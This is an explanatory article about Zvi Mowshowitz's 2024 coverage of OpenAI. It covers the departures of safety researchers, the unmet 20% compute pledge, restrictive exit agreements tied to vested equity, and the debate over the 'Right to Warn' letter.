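# Zvi Mowshowitz's June 2024 Coverage of OpenAI's Governance, Departures and Nakasone Appointment

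## OpenAI in May 2024 and Mowshowitz's reporting on it

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who used to be a trader and a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, covers artificial intelligence weekly. In May and June 2024 he published several long posts on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The posts covered the resignation of its leading safety researchers, the contracts that had kept former employees quiet, and the appointment to its board of Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency.

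Mowshowitz is a commentator who does very little of his own reporting. A typical post quotes at length from press coverage and from what the people involved have said in public, mostly on Twitter, with his own verdicts in between. This puts much of the public record in one place, including statements by people he thinks are badly wrong. For these posts he asked around about how unusual the contracts were, and someone who drafts such agreements for a living contacted him, but the documents and inside accounts came from journalists, above all Kelsey Piper of Vox. His agreement with a news story therefore doesn't independently confirm it. He also thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, and he judges companies in that light.

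The posts, in order:

- Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (20 May 2024), on the resignations and the first reports about the exit contracts.
- *OpenAI: Fallout* (28 May 2024), on the documents Vox then published and what staff and outsiders should conclude from them.
- *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* (17 June 2024), on the firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and an open letter from current and former staff of AI companies.
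- *AI #69: Nice* (20 June 2024), a weekly roundup with a section on Nakasone, a subject he had put off partly because of jury duty.

### The board crisis and the resignations

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The non-profit's board stayed in charge when the company added a for-profit arm. On 17 November 2023 that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff revolted, Sutskever said he regretted his part, and within days Altman was back and Sutskever was off the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on anonymous sources, reports that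 Sutskever never returned to work.

Sutskever had also jointly led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. On 14 May 2024, a day after the company released its GPT-4o model, he and his co-lead, Jan Leike, resigned. Sutskever said a warm farewell and expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI safely, while Leike wrote only "I resigned".

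Three days later he explained himself in a thread that *Exodus* reproduces in full. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted far more effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, societal impact and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not mention Altman, an omission Mowshowitz called conspicuous.

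Altman first responded graciously, agreeing with Leike that "we have a lot more to do". On 18 May he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a long joint statement. They credited the company with raising awareness of AGI's risks, working carefully on the release of GPT-4, and creating its Preparedness Framework, a policy adopted in 2023 and meant to keep safety work in step with each new model. They wrote that delivering future systems safely would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", and that they would delay releases if necessary. They did not mention compute or the Superalignment team.

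Mowshowitz thought the statement was empty. He had GPT-4o look for anything in it that was not already public, and reported that nothing was new. Kahn saw a shift of emphasis towards testing the models OpenAI was currently building and away from theoretical work on how to make later ones safe. His reading rests on a few phrases about feedback loops and "empirical understanding", and the two men who issued the statement also promised research on "different timescales". If Kahn is right, they had answered Leike on priorities but not on resources.

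OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. It described this as integrating the work more deeply with its research groups, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). John Schulman, another cofounder, took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated team. Axios noted that Google and Meta had made similar changes, and the companies argued that safety work should be spread throughout an organisation. Critics replied that only a separate team reliably gets resources and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team's case fits neither argument well, since it was separate and led by the chief scientist but by most accounts still could not get the chips it asked for.

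### The 20% promise

Leike's complaint about compute mattered because OpenAI had publicly pledged a share of it to alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. It hoped to solve the core technical problems in that time by building an automated researcher of roughly human ability and then running it at great scale. Leike welcomed the pledge, tweeting that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

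OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so later purchases did not increase the amount. It pledged this compute to the problem, and although the team was its "chief basic research bet", it expected many other teams to contribute. Retellings often overstate the pledge. Lawfare, for instance, described it as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, for the team.

Because the commitment was fixed at a fifth of the 2023 amount, its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the total grew. If compute doubled every year, for example, the commitment would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two, and 1.25% by July 2027. Zack Stein-Perlman, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Exodus*, made this point and said he was confused about why people thought the commitment was big. In *Fallout*, Mowshowitz granted that it was not much of OpenAI's expected future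 budget but still considered it substantial in practice.

Nobody had settled the timing either. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or just 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have provided almost no compute by May 2024 and still been on track.

The reports of what happened are fairly consistent. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It drew on an ordinary budget that the company reset each quarter, and when it asked for extra capacity between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn. TechCrunch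 had already published a similar account from one member of the team. All these sources were anonymous, and TechCrunch's may be one of Kahn's six, so Mowshowitz was too quick to write that TechCrunch "confirms" the breach.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the November crisis, which fits the idea that the team was being punished for Sutskever's vote against Altman. One said it had been there from the beginning. If that source is right, OpenAI was neglecting its pledge soon after making it, and the fight over Altman can explain only part of the trouble. Mowshowitz thought a culture clash or political fight was a likelier cause than a lack of money, because OpenAI could raise capital so easily.

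By the time of *Fallout*, Mowshowitz was calling the promise a lie. He dismissed the argument from ambiguity as "Obvious Nonsense" and argued that OpenAI either had the power to honour the commitment or knew when it made the commitment that it could not. Only the second would make it a lie, and the evidence from May 2024 went no further than a broken promise. Even "broken" needs a small qualification, because three of the four years remained and OpenAI could in theory have given the compute to other teams. Mowshowitz answered that OpenAI had admitted nothing, explained nothing and offered no other route to the same goal.

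Later reporting has strengthened Mowshowitz's case. In April 2026 his *OpenAI #16* quoted a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who worked on or closely with the team said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money. The percentage may refer to the company's total compute at the time and not to the 2023 base. But even if the total had doubled since 2023, 1% to 2% of it would be 2% to 4% of the base, still short of the pledge. The article also reports that Murati told Leike to stop pressing, saying the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say that, and if others in the leadership had thought so in July 2023, "lie" begins to seem an accurate description of the pledge.

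By then, people had also made career decisions based on the pledge. Leike told The New Yorker it was "a pretty effective retention tool", and Aschenbrenner, whose account *OpenAI #8* summarises, said it had been a key part of recruiting for the team.

### How many safety researchers had left

*Exodus* lists seven safety researchers who had left within six months. Mowshowitz took the list from a writer he calls Shakeel, removed Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, and added Ryan Lowe. He then recalled an interview in which Leike had put the Superalignment team at about 20 people, and wrote that losing seven "seems like rather a lot", though he said he had no full count of who belonged in the comparison. Some of the seven worked outside Superalignment, so the comparison wrongly implies that the team lost 35% of its members.

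| Researcher | How they left | Link to the Superalignment team |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Resigned, May 2024 | Joint head |
| Jan Leike | Resigned, May 2024 | Joint head |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Fired, April 2024 | Contributor to the launch announcement |
| Pavel Izmailov | Fired, April 2024 | Co-author of its best-known paper |
| William Saunders | Resigned, February 2024 | Member, according to *Exodus* |
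| Daniel Kokotajlo | Resigned, April 2024 | None known; a governance researcher |
| Ryan Lowe | Left, date not given | Unclear; worked closely with Leike |

So five of the seven have a clear link to the team, and OpenAI had fired two of those five over alleged leaks. The team's size is also uncertain. Kahn reports that about 25 people were still on it when OpenAI shut it down, after its two heads had left. Adding back the five departures gives a team of about 30, which means it lost roughly one in six members. If the team had 20 members, Leike's older figure, it lost one in four.

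A comment under the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024) offers a cleaner comparison. Twelve people wrote the team's December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, and four of them had left by mid-May: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. That is a heavy loss in five months, especially since it included both heads of the team.

Mowshowitz's other count is much weaker. He asked three chatbots to name the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on AGI safety, found that over 70% of those named no longer worked there, and concluded that this was "enemy action". The lists cover the company's whole history, and he gives no figure for how many senior researchers leave any technology company over a similar period. Chatbots also tend to name famous people, and several of those named, including Dario Amodei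 of the rival company Anthropic, became famous for safety work after leaving OpenAI. The first version also wrongly counted Miles Brundage as having left, which Mowshowitz later corrected.

His view of the overall trend was better supported. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that, of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, based on his own view of who counts. He said "it's just people sort of individually giving up", though he could not speak to everyone's reasons. But Goldman also names eight others who left, including Schulman, who had taken over from Leike three months before. A spokesperson told her that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". That September, the company set up a mission alignment team with the broader job of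 promoting its stated mission, but it has since disbanded that team too and reassigned its seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* (2026).

### Where Mowshowitz stood by the end of May

He wrote in *Exodus* that the resignations alone would have been ominous, but one could have put them down to personal fallout from November. He found them damning in combination with the compute and the news that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. If former staff could not speak, their silence was no longer evidence that things were fine. He didn't expect investors to care much.

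*Fallout*, published eight days later, on the day OpenAI announced a new board committee on safety and security, is harsher. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI under Altman fell short of the standards for an ordinary corporation, let alone one building AGI. He thought it would be highly reasonable for the new board to fire Altman, and that if all this was not enough for it to do so, the non-profit structure had proved irrelevant in practice. He advised people against taking jobs at OpenAI, including safety jobs, because he thought the money and company culture would change most of them before they changed anything. He asked anyone who could show him that the situation was better than it looked to get in touch, and closed by daring OpenAI to prove him wrong.

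In a comment on *Fallout*, one reader asked why it had taken Mowshowitz so long. The reader pointed out that about two months earlier, Mowshowitz had written that he liked Altman and that Altman "strives for what he believes is good". Another reader replied that in the next lines of the same post, Mowshowitz had called Altman very high in power seeking and written that "By all reports, you cannot trust what this man tells you." The first reader answered that still older posts had been kinder. Mowshowitz did not trust Altman's word in the spring either, but he had believed that Altman meant well. *Fallout* is severe, but it never says whether he still believed this.

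## How OpenAI's exit agreements silenced former staff

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, and the terms of that equity gave the company power over people who left. In 2024 the equity consisted of profit participation units, each a claim on future profits up to a cap. Units vest in stages as an employee keeps working, and people at start-ups tend to regard vested equity as permanently theirs, like salary they have already received.

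On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that people leaving OpenAI could lose all their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. Five days later, she reported in Vox on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and published the most important ones. Most of what outsiders know about the agreements comes from those two articles and from former staff who spoke up afterwards.

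### How the agreements worked

Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, a former employee who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving would lose their vested units. A general release is normally a promise not to bring legal claims against the employer, so someone joining OpenAI had little reason to think the phrase meant anything more.

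Departing staff saw the full text of the exit agreement only on leaving. It included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and a clause requiring signers to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. According to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from around the end of May 2024, anyone who broke the terms was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. In return, signers got only permission to keep units they had already earned.

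The clause applied to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which left some doubt about how much criticism it covered. Beth Barnes, who signed it and later became head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, remembers assuming that it could not possibly cover true and reasonable remarks. Because signatories' liability was unlimited, few would want to test that assumption.

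OpenAI also pressed departing staff to sign quickly. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the equity terms allowed 60. When one person asked for another week, a representative said the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Even the drafter of such contracts who had contacted Mowshowitz to defend OpenAI thought seven days was unacceptable and said 21 would be more typical.

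Most people signed. When one person refused and went to a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers in which it no longer mentioned cancelling his units, but warned that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI's equity does not trade on a stock exchange, so tender offers, which are sales the company organises, were then the only practical way to turn units into cash. Without access to them, he would have kept valuable units he could not sell, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had taken nothing from him. Piper could not establish who authorised this.

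*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the exit agreements, including several who went on to work in AI policy or at organisations that evaluate AI models. One commenter objected that people in such jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway. Another replied that they sometimes have to, and that having a hidden personal reason not to is then a big deal.

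Barnes said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and she didn't think it had ever occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity or stop her selling it. The agreement probably had some effect on her, but mainly because she wanted a reputation for honoring agreements. In her experience, three other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over researchers and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. If her experience is typical, removing the non-disparagement clause would only partly free people to speak.

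### What Altman knew

Altman responded to Piper's first article on Twitter on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he added.

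Piper then published the holding company's incorporation documents, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023. All three signatures on the signature page were his. The documents contained the 60-day rule and also allowed OpenAI to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it fired, and to decide who could take part in tender offers.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly required a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI did not respond when Piper asked whether the documents contradicted Altman's statements.

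The documents do not prove that Altman lied. Chief executives sign long documents prepared by lawyers, and the exit documents he apologized for were, according to Piper, signed by other people. But Altman had signed a document that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity, and Mowshowitz argued that lawyers would not slip in such an unusual clause without consulting anyone. The evidence against Kwon is stronger because he signed the letter that made the threat.

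In April 2025, Todor Markov, a researcher who had left OpenAI and moved to Anthropic, told a federal court that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement", as Fortune (2025) reported. He made the claim in a declaration filed with a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. This is one person's account, and he was working for a competitor when he gave it.

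### A threat that OpenAI never carried out

OpenAI's main defence, as it told Piper, was that "We have not and never will take away vested equity," even from people who had left without signing. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had believed he was giving up his units by refusing to sign.

When people asked whether OpenAI might take their units for nothing, the company answered that it never had. Mowshowitz wrote that this was "not that different from saying that you might do it in the future". He had also argued in May that a company with a reputation for being vindictive often gets its way without doing anything. If a threat gets nearly everyone to sign, the company has almost nobody to punish, and its record stays clean. An idle threat that everyone ignored would leave the same record, but Piper found that most former staff gave in.

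### What OpenAI gave up

On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it would release former employees from existing clauses, unless OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them in return. Piper later said this exception applied to Sutskever and probably to the leaders of Anthropic. OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not their owner had signed the exit papers, but it did not promise that everyone could sell them.

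The emails that followed came in at least two versions. William Saunders, formerly of the Superalignment team, quoted one in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, before employees received equity, got a different one. It stated that OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". (Non-solicitation clauses typically forbid recruiting former colleagues.)

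The first wording covers the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause, but only states an intention, which a company can change. The second waives two provisions outright but leaves the rest in force. Schlatter noticed the problem when he wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him, because he was still barred from revealing that there had been anything to release him from. He wrote to human resources for permission and got it. He said he might have been unusually cautious, but wondered whether others were staying quiet for the same reason.

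OpenAI told Barnes by email that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions of the general release, and that it did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents she had signed. She was unsure of the email's legal status, because the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties. But her legal advice was that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable anyway, and she thought it would be totally against OpenAI's interests to sue someone over reasonable criticism about safety.

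Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's phrase "does not intend to enforce" would not give him as much comfort as he would like, which is fair. But he was wrong to claim elsewhere in the post that this was all OpenAI had said. Schlatter's and Barnes's emails, which he quotes, released them from the non-disparagement clause.

It was also unclear how many people had received an email. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only five people who had publicly confirmed their release, and suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone. Schlatter's experience is one reason to distrust that count. Piper was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees who had talked to her before the releases all later told her they had been released, and she could see nothing they had in common that would have let OpenAI single them out. She said people who had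 signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but could reliably get a release by asking.

### Who could sell, and how much

OpenAI still controlled sales of its equity. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), published on 11 June, reported that the company had held three tender offers since 2021 and hoped to hold about one a year. In at least two of them, current employees could sell up to $10 million and former employees only $2 million. Former staff typically had to wait months longer to sell. Those who had joined competitors could sell only through separate deals with OpenAI or investors it had approved.

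An employee with $5 million in vested units could sell everything in one offer. After leaving, they would need three offers, selling $2 million, $2 million and then $1 million. With one offer a year, they would depend on OpenAI's goodwill for at least two years after the first sale. A rising price would make them richer but prolong the wait. If the price doubled after the first sale, their remaining $3 million would become $6 million, and they would still hold $4 million after the second sale.

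OpenAI told staff that it held separate sales for current and former employees to avoid delaying current employees' sales, and to learn how much current employees wanted to sell before agreeing terms with former ones. It excluded competitors' staff because the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included unannounced deals with Microsoft. These are plausible reasons for separate sales, but they do not explain why former staff could sell only a fifth as much as current staff.

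Some former employees also asked whether OpenAI could take their units for nothing. OpenAI reserved the right to buy back the units of anyone who left "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" for their "Fair Market Value", and each time employees received units, they had to send the US tax authority a form valuing the grant at $0. That valuation does not show that OpenAI could take the units for nothing, because a claim on future profits might be worth nothing when granted and a great deal a few years later. But OpenAI did not explain how it would set the price, and said only that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

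The company also told CNBC that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure", and that it did not expect this to change. Its statement to Piper in May had covered where people worked but not what they had signed. The new statement still covered only the price at which people could sell, not the amount, and Mowshowitz noted that an expectation is "not exactly a promise". He also conceded that restricting sales was not very unusual, citing Rippling, which had barred employees of competitors from selling.

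OpenAI changed its stock sale rules at about the time he published this. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), from 24 June, describes a document that the company had shared with shareholders the week before. All sellers would have the same limit, and former staff at competitors could join the ordinary offers. OpenAI would not force anyone to sell their stock back at fair market value, and would revise its documents to match. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors would buy.

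That advantage mattered in the next sale, in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that everyone eligible could apply to sell $10 million, but that OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million. Because $2 billion of stock was eligible, up to $400 million might go unsold, and former staff would bear any shortfall. In the worst case, the person with $5 million would again need three offers to sell it all.

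Later sales were much larger. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and OpenAI raised the individual limit to $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In 2026 the company itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Barnes had been unable to donate her equity, and the June 2024 document did not mention donations. Then, in November 2025, OpenAI told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could give them to charity, according to Field's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*.

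### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The agreements may also have been illegal, because US law protects people who report violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC. On 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed up with a letter to the SEC's chairman, which The Washington Post (2024) obtained from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

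The allegations, which the whistleblowers' law firm lists in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), went beyond the exit papers. According to the firm, OpenAI:

- made no exception in its non-disparagement clauses for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
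- required them to keep agreements secret that themselves contained violations;
- made them waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper one, and make it inform all past and current staff of their rights. He argued that OpenAI's changes in May were not enough. He pointed out that in the first case of this kind, the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR even though the company had agreed to correct its agreements.

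OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC told Business Insider that it does not comment on whether a submission exists (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024). Kohn said the agency had responded to the complaint, but no outcome is publicly known.

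On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, records of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. His staff had asked for documents in July and received none. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May". This statement was firmer than the emails, in some of which the company had said only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. It also omitted the exception for mutual promises.

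None of the reports on the later sales mentions OpenAI suing a former employee under the old agreements or shutting one out of a sale. People who leave have also become much quicker to criticise the company. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three researchers publicly disputed their dismissals in October 2026, about a week after OpenAI fired them. They said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information.

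## What departing staff said, and the right to warn letter

After OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement agreements, former employees could say why they had left. Daniel Kokotajlo and Carroll Wainwright did so in the first week of June 2024, and both signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect staff who warn about risks. Mowshowitz reproduced their two statements and the letter in *OpenAI #8*.

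### Why Kokotajlo and Wainwright left

Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting. He wrote that he resigned in April "after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly" in building AGI. He had joined hoping that OpenAI would put much more into safety research as its systems grew more capable, but it "never made this pivot". He had told Altman as much in 2023. According to the New York Times, Altman claimed to agree with him, but nothing much changed. Mowshowitz called this "the pattern" and commented that "Altman will tell you what you want to hear."

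Kokotajlo told OpenAI he could not sign its exit agreement because he thought the policy unethical. The equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and press estimates put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI. In the end he kept the equity. In May he wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say. He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

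That agreement may be one reason he offered so few specifics. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, warned that anyone hoping for shocking allegations would be disappointed. In the press coverage, he found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but within two weeks it confirmed that it had tested an early version of Bing in India without a safety board's approval. According to *OpenAI #16*, the New Yorker later reported that Altman had not mentioned this to OpenAI's directors during many hours of briefings. Kokotajlo's one checkable claim therefore held up, though it is limited evidence for judging a whole company.

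Wainwright, who had worked on alignment and cofounded the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote that his faith in OpenAI's structure had "significantly waned" over the previous six months, roughly the time since Altman's return. He feared that the board could not effectively control the for-profit, and that the for-profit could not put the mission first when the incentive to make money was so strong. If so, he thought, the duty to hold the company to its mission would fall first to individual employees.

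In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company in which the non-profit holds 26%. All but one of the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board. This leaves almost nobody on the non-profit's board whose only job is to watch the company, though it doesn't prove that the directors put profit first.

Sutskever instead founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, that would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In *AI #69* Mowshowitz called this "The Worst Possible Thing", though he believed Sutskever had the best of intentions, and complained that Sutskever had said nothing meaningful about how he would make the superintelligence safe.

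### What the letter asked for

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on 4 June. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees signed anonymously, as did two of the former ones. The named signatories were Kokotajlo, Wainwright, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, from Google DeepMind. Only Nanda signed by name while still working at one of the companies. He said he had nothing to warn about and wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter.

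Mowshowitz found it telling that no current OpenAI employee would sign the letter by name, but he noted that the signatories were a small percentage of everyone who had worked there.

They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to tell anyone. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

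1. **Criticism.** The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity someone has already earned.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former staff can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation, in a way that verifiably hides who they are.
3. **Open debate.** Staff can also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
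4. **Confidential information as a last resort.** The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous channel exists, staff should try it first. Until then they stay free to go to the public.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to an anonymous hotline that OpenAI had opened in April. Google declined to comment.

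The signatories turned to the companies because the law gave them little protection. Mowshowitz summarises a CNN article by Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free. Lessig explained that employees have a right to report illegal activity, but that this right does not cover building something dangerous if doing so is legal.

One reader of *OpenAI #8*, who described themselves as a securities litigator, thought that OpenAI's staff were better protected than this suggests. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron fraud, protects whistleblowers at publicly traded companies, and the Supreme Court has extended it to employees of their contractors. If OpenAI counted as a contractor to Microsoft, an employee who believed it was hiding serious security risks could argue that Microsoft's shareholders were not being told about them.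 The argument is ingenious, but it treats a danger to the public as a matter of what investors knew. The commenter also acknowledged that the Act does not protect anyone who goes to the press.

### The dispute over confidential information

Most of the argument was about the fourth principle. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but called this version "obviously crazy". He thought publishing a lab's confidential information could be dangerous even when done with good motives, and that the principle would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will".

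Achiam also thought it would upset an unwritten bargain under which staff at the leading labs had always been free to worry in public about AI destroying the world, often with their bosses' support, provided they never shared confidential information. If safety researchers now reserved the right to share it, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and they would lose their influence. He would have settled for a right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material, which is close to the signatories' third principle.

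"Carte blanche" is an unfair description of the letter, which tells staff to use an adequate internal process first and to avoid releasing anything unnecessarily. But the signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the employee decides, Achiam has a point. The signatories also required an adequate process to reach regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board, whereas OpenAI's hotline went to the company's own staff. Under the letter's terms, OpenAI employees could therefore have gone straight to the public in June 2024.

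Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. She said colleagues had sought out her ethical concerns in launch discussions, knowing that she might delay or stop the launch. They trusted her to be reasonable and didn't want to go ahead if there was a serious problem. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy. Her experience shows that a company can welcome someone who may object to a launch. But Achiam also worried about people who might object in a meeting and then talk about it outside, and Askell did not describe doing that.

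In making the case for the letter, Hilton wrote that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was thorough, but that outsiders could not tell whether the company was following it. An employee who saw a company break a commitment could tell only that company, because confidentiality agreements ruled out going public. He credited OpenAI with no longer threatening people's vested equity, but it could still fire and sue them.

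According to Mowshowitz's summary, Saunders and Ziegler stressed that the aim was to get companies to create a proper channel that people would actually use. A company has little reason to build one if it faces no consequences for failing to. The best argument for the fourth principle is that it gives companies a reason, since a company with a good channel can expect to hear about problems before the public does. The company still cannot eliminate the risk of disclosure, because staff could go public if the channel failed them.

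### Mowshowitz's alternative

Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be "entirely uncontroversial", though he wished everyone luck with creating a culture of open criticism. He rejected Achiam's phrase "carte blanche" for the fourth but agreed that it went too far. He expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage, and he did not believe any company's promise not to retaliate. He wanted a regulator that could receive confidential information and act on it. Without one, he would fall back on "the true honor system", in which people break the rules when the danger is grave enough and accept the punishment. He described this as a duty to warn, not a right, and admitted that "ideally we would like to do better".

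His model was Kokotajlo, who "took a stand, and accepted the consequences". Kokotajlo risked his equity to keep the right to criticise, which the first principle would give everyone without that risk. But he did not break confidentiality, so we can't learn much from his example about what happens to someone who publishes a company's secrets.

It does suggest how many people would give up a lot to speak. Most of those who faced the same choice at OpenAI signed. An honour system protects none of them, and people who stay silent don't necessarily have the weakest evidence. A researcher with a mortgage, or a visa that depends on the job, may know more than a colleague who can afford to be fired. Serious personal risk does discourage frivolous leaks, as Mowshowitz wanted, but it favours people with savings and conviction as much as people who are right.

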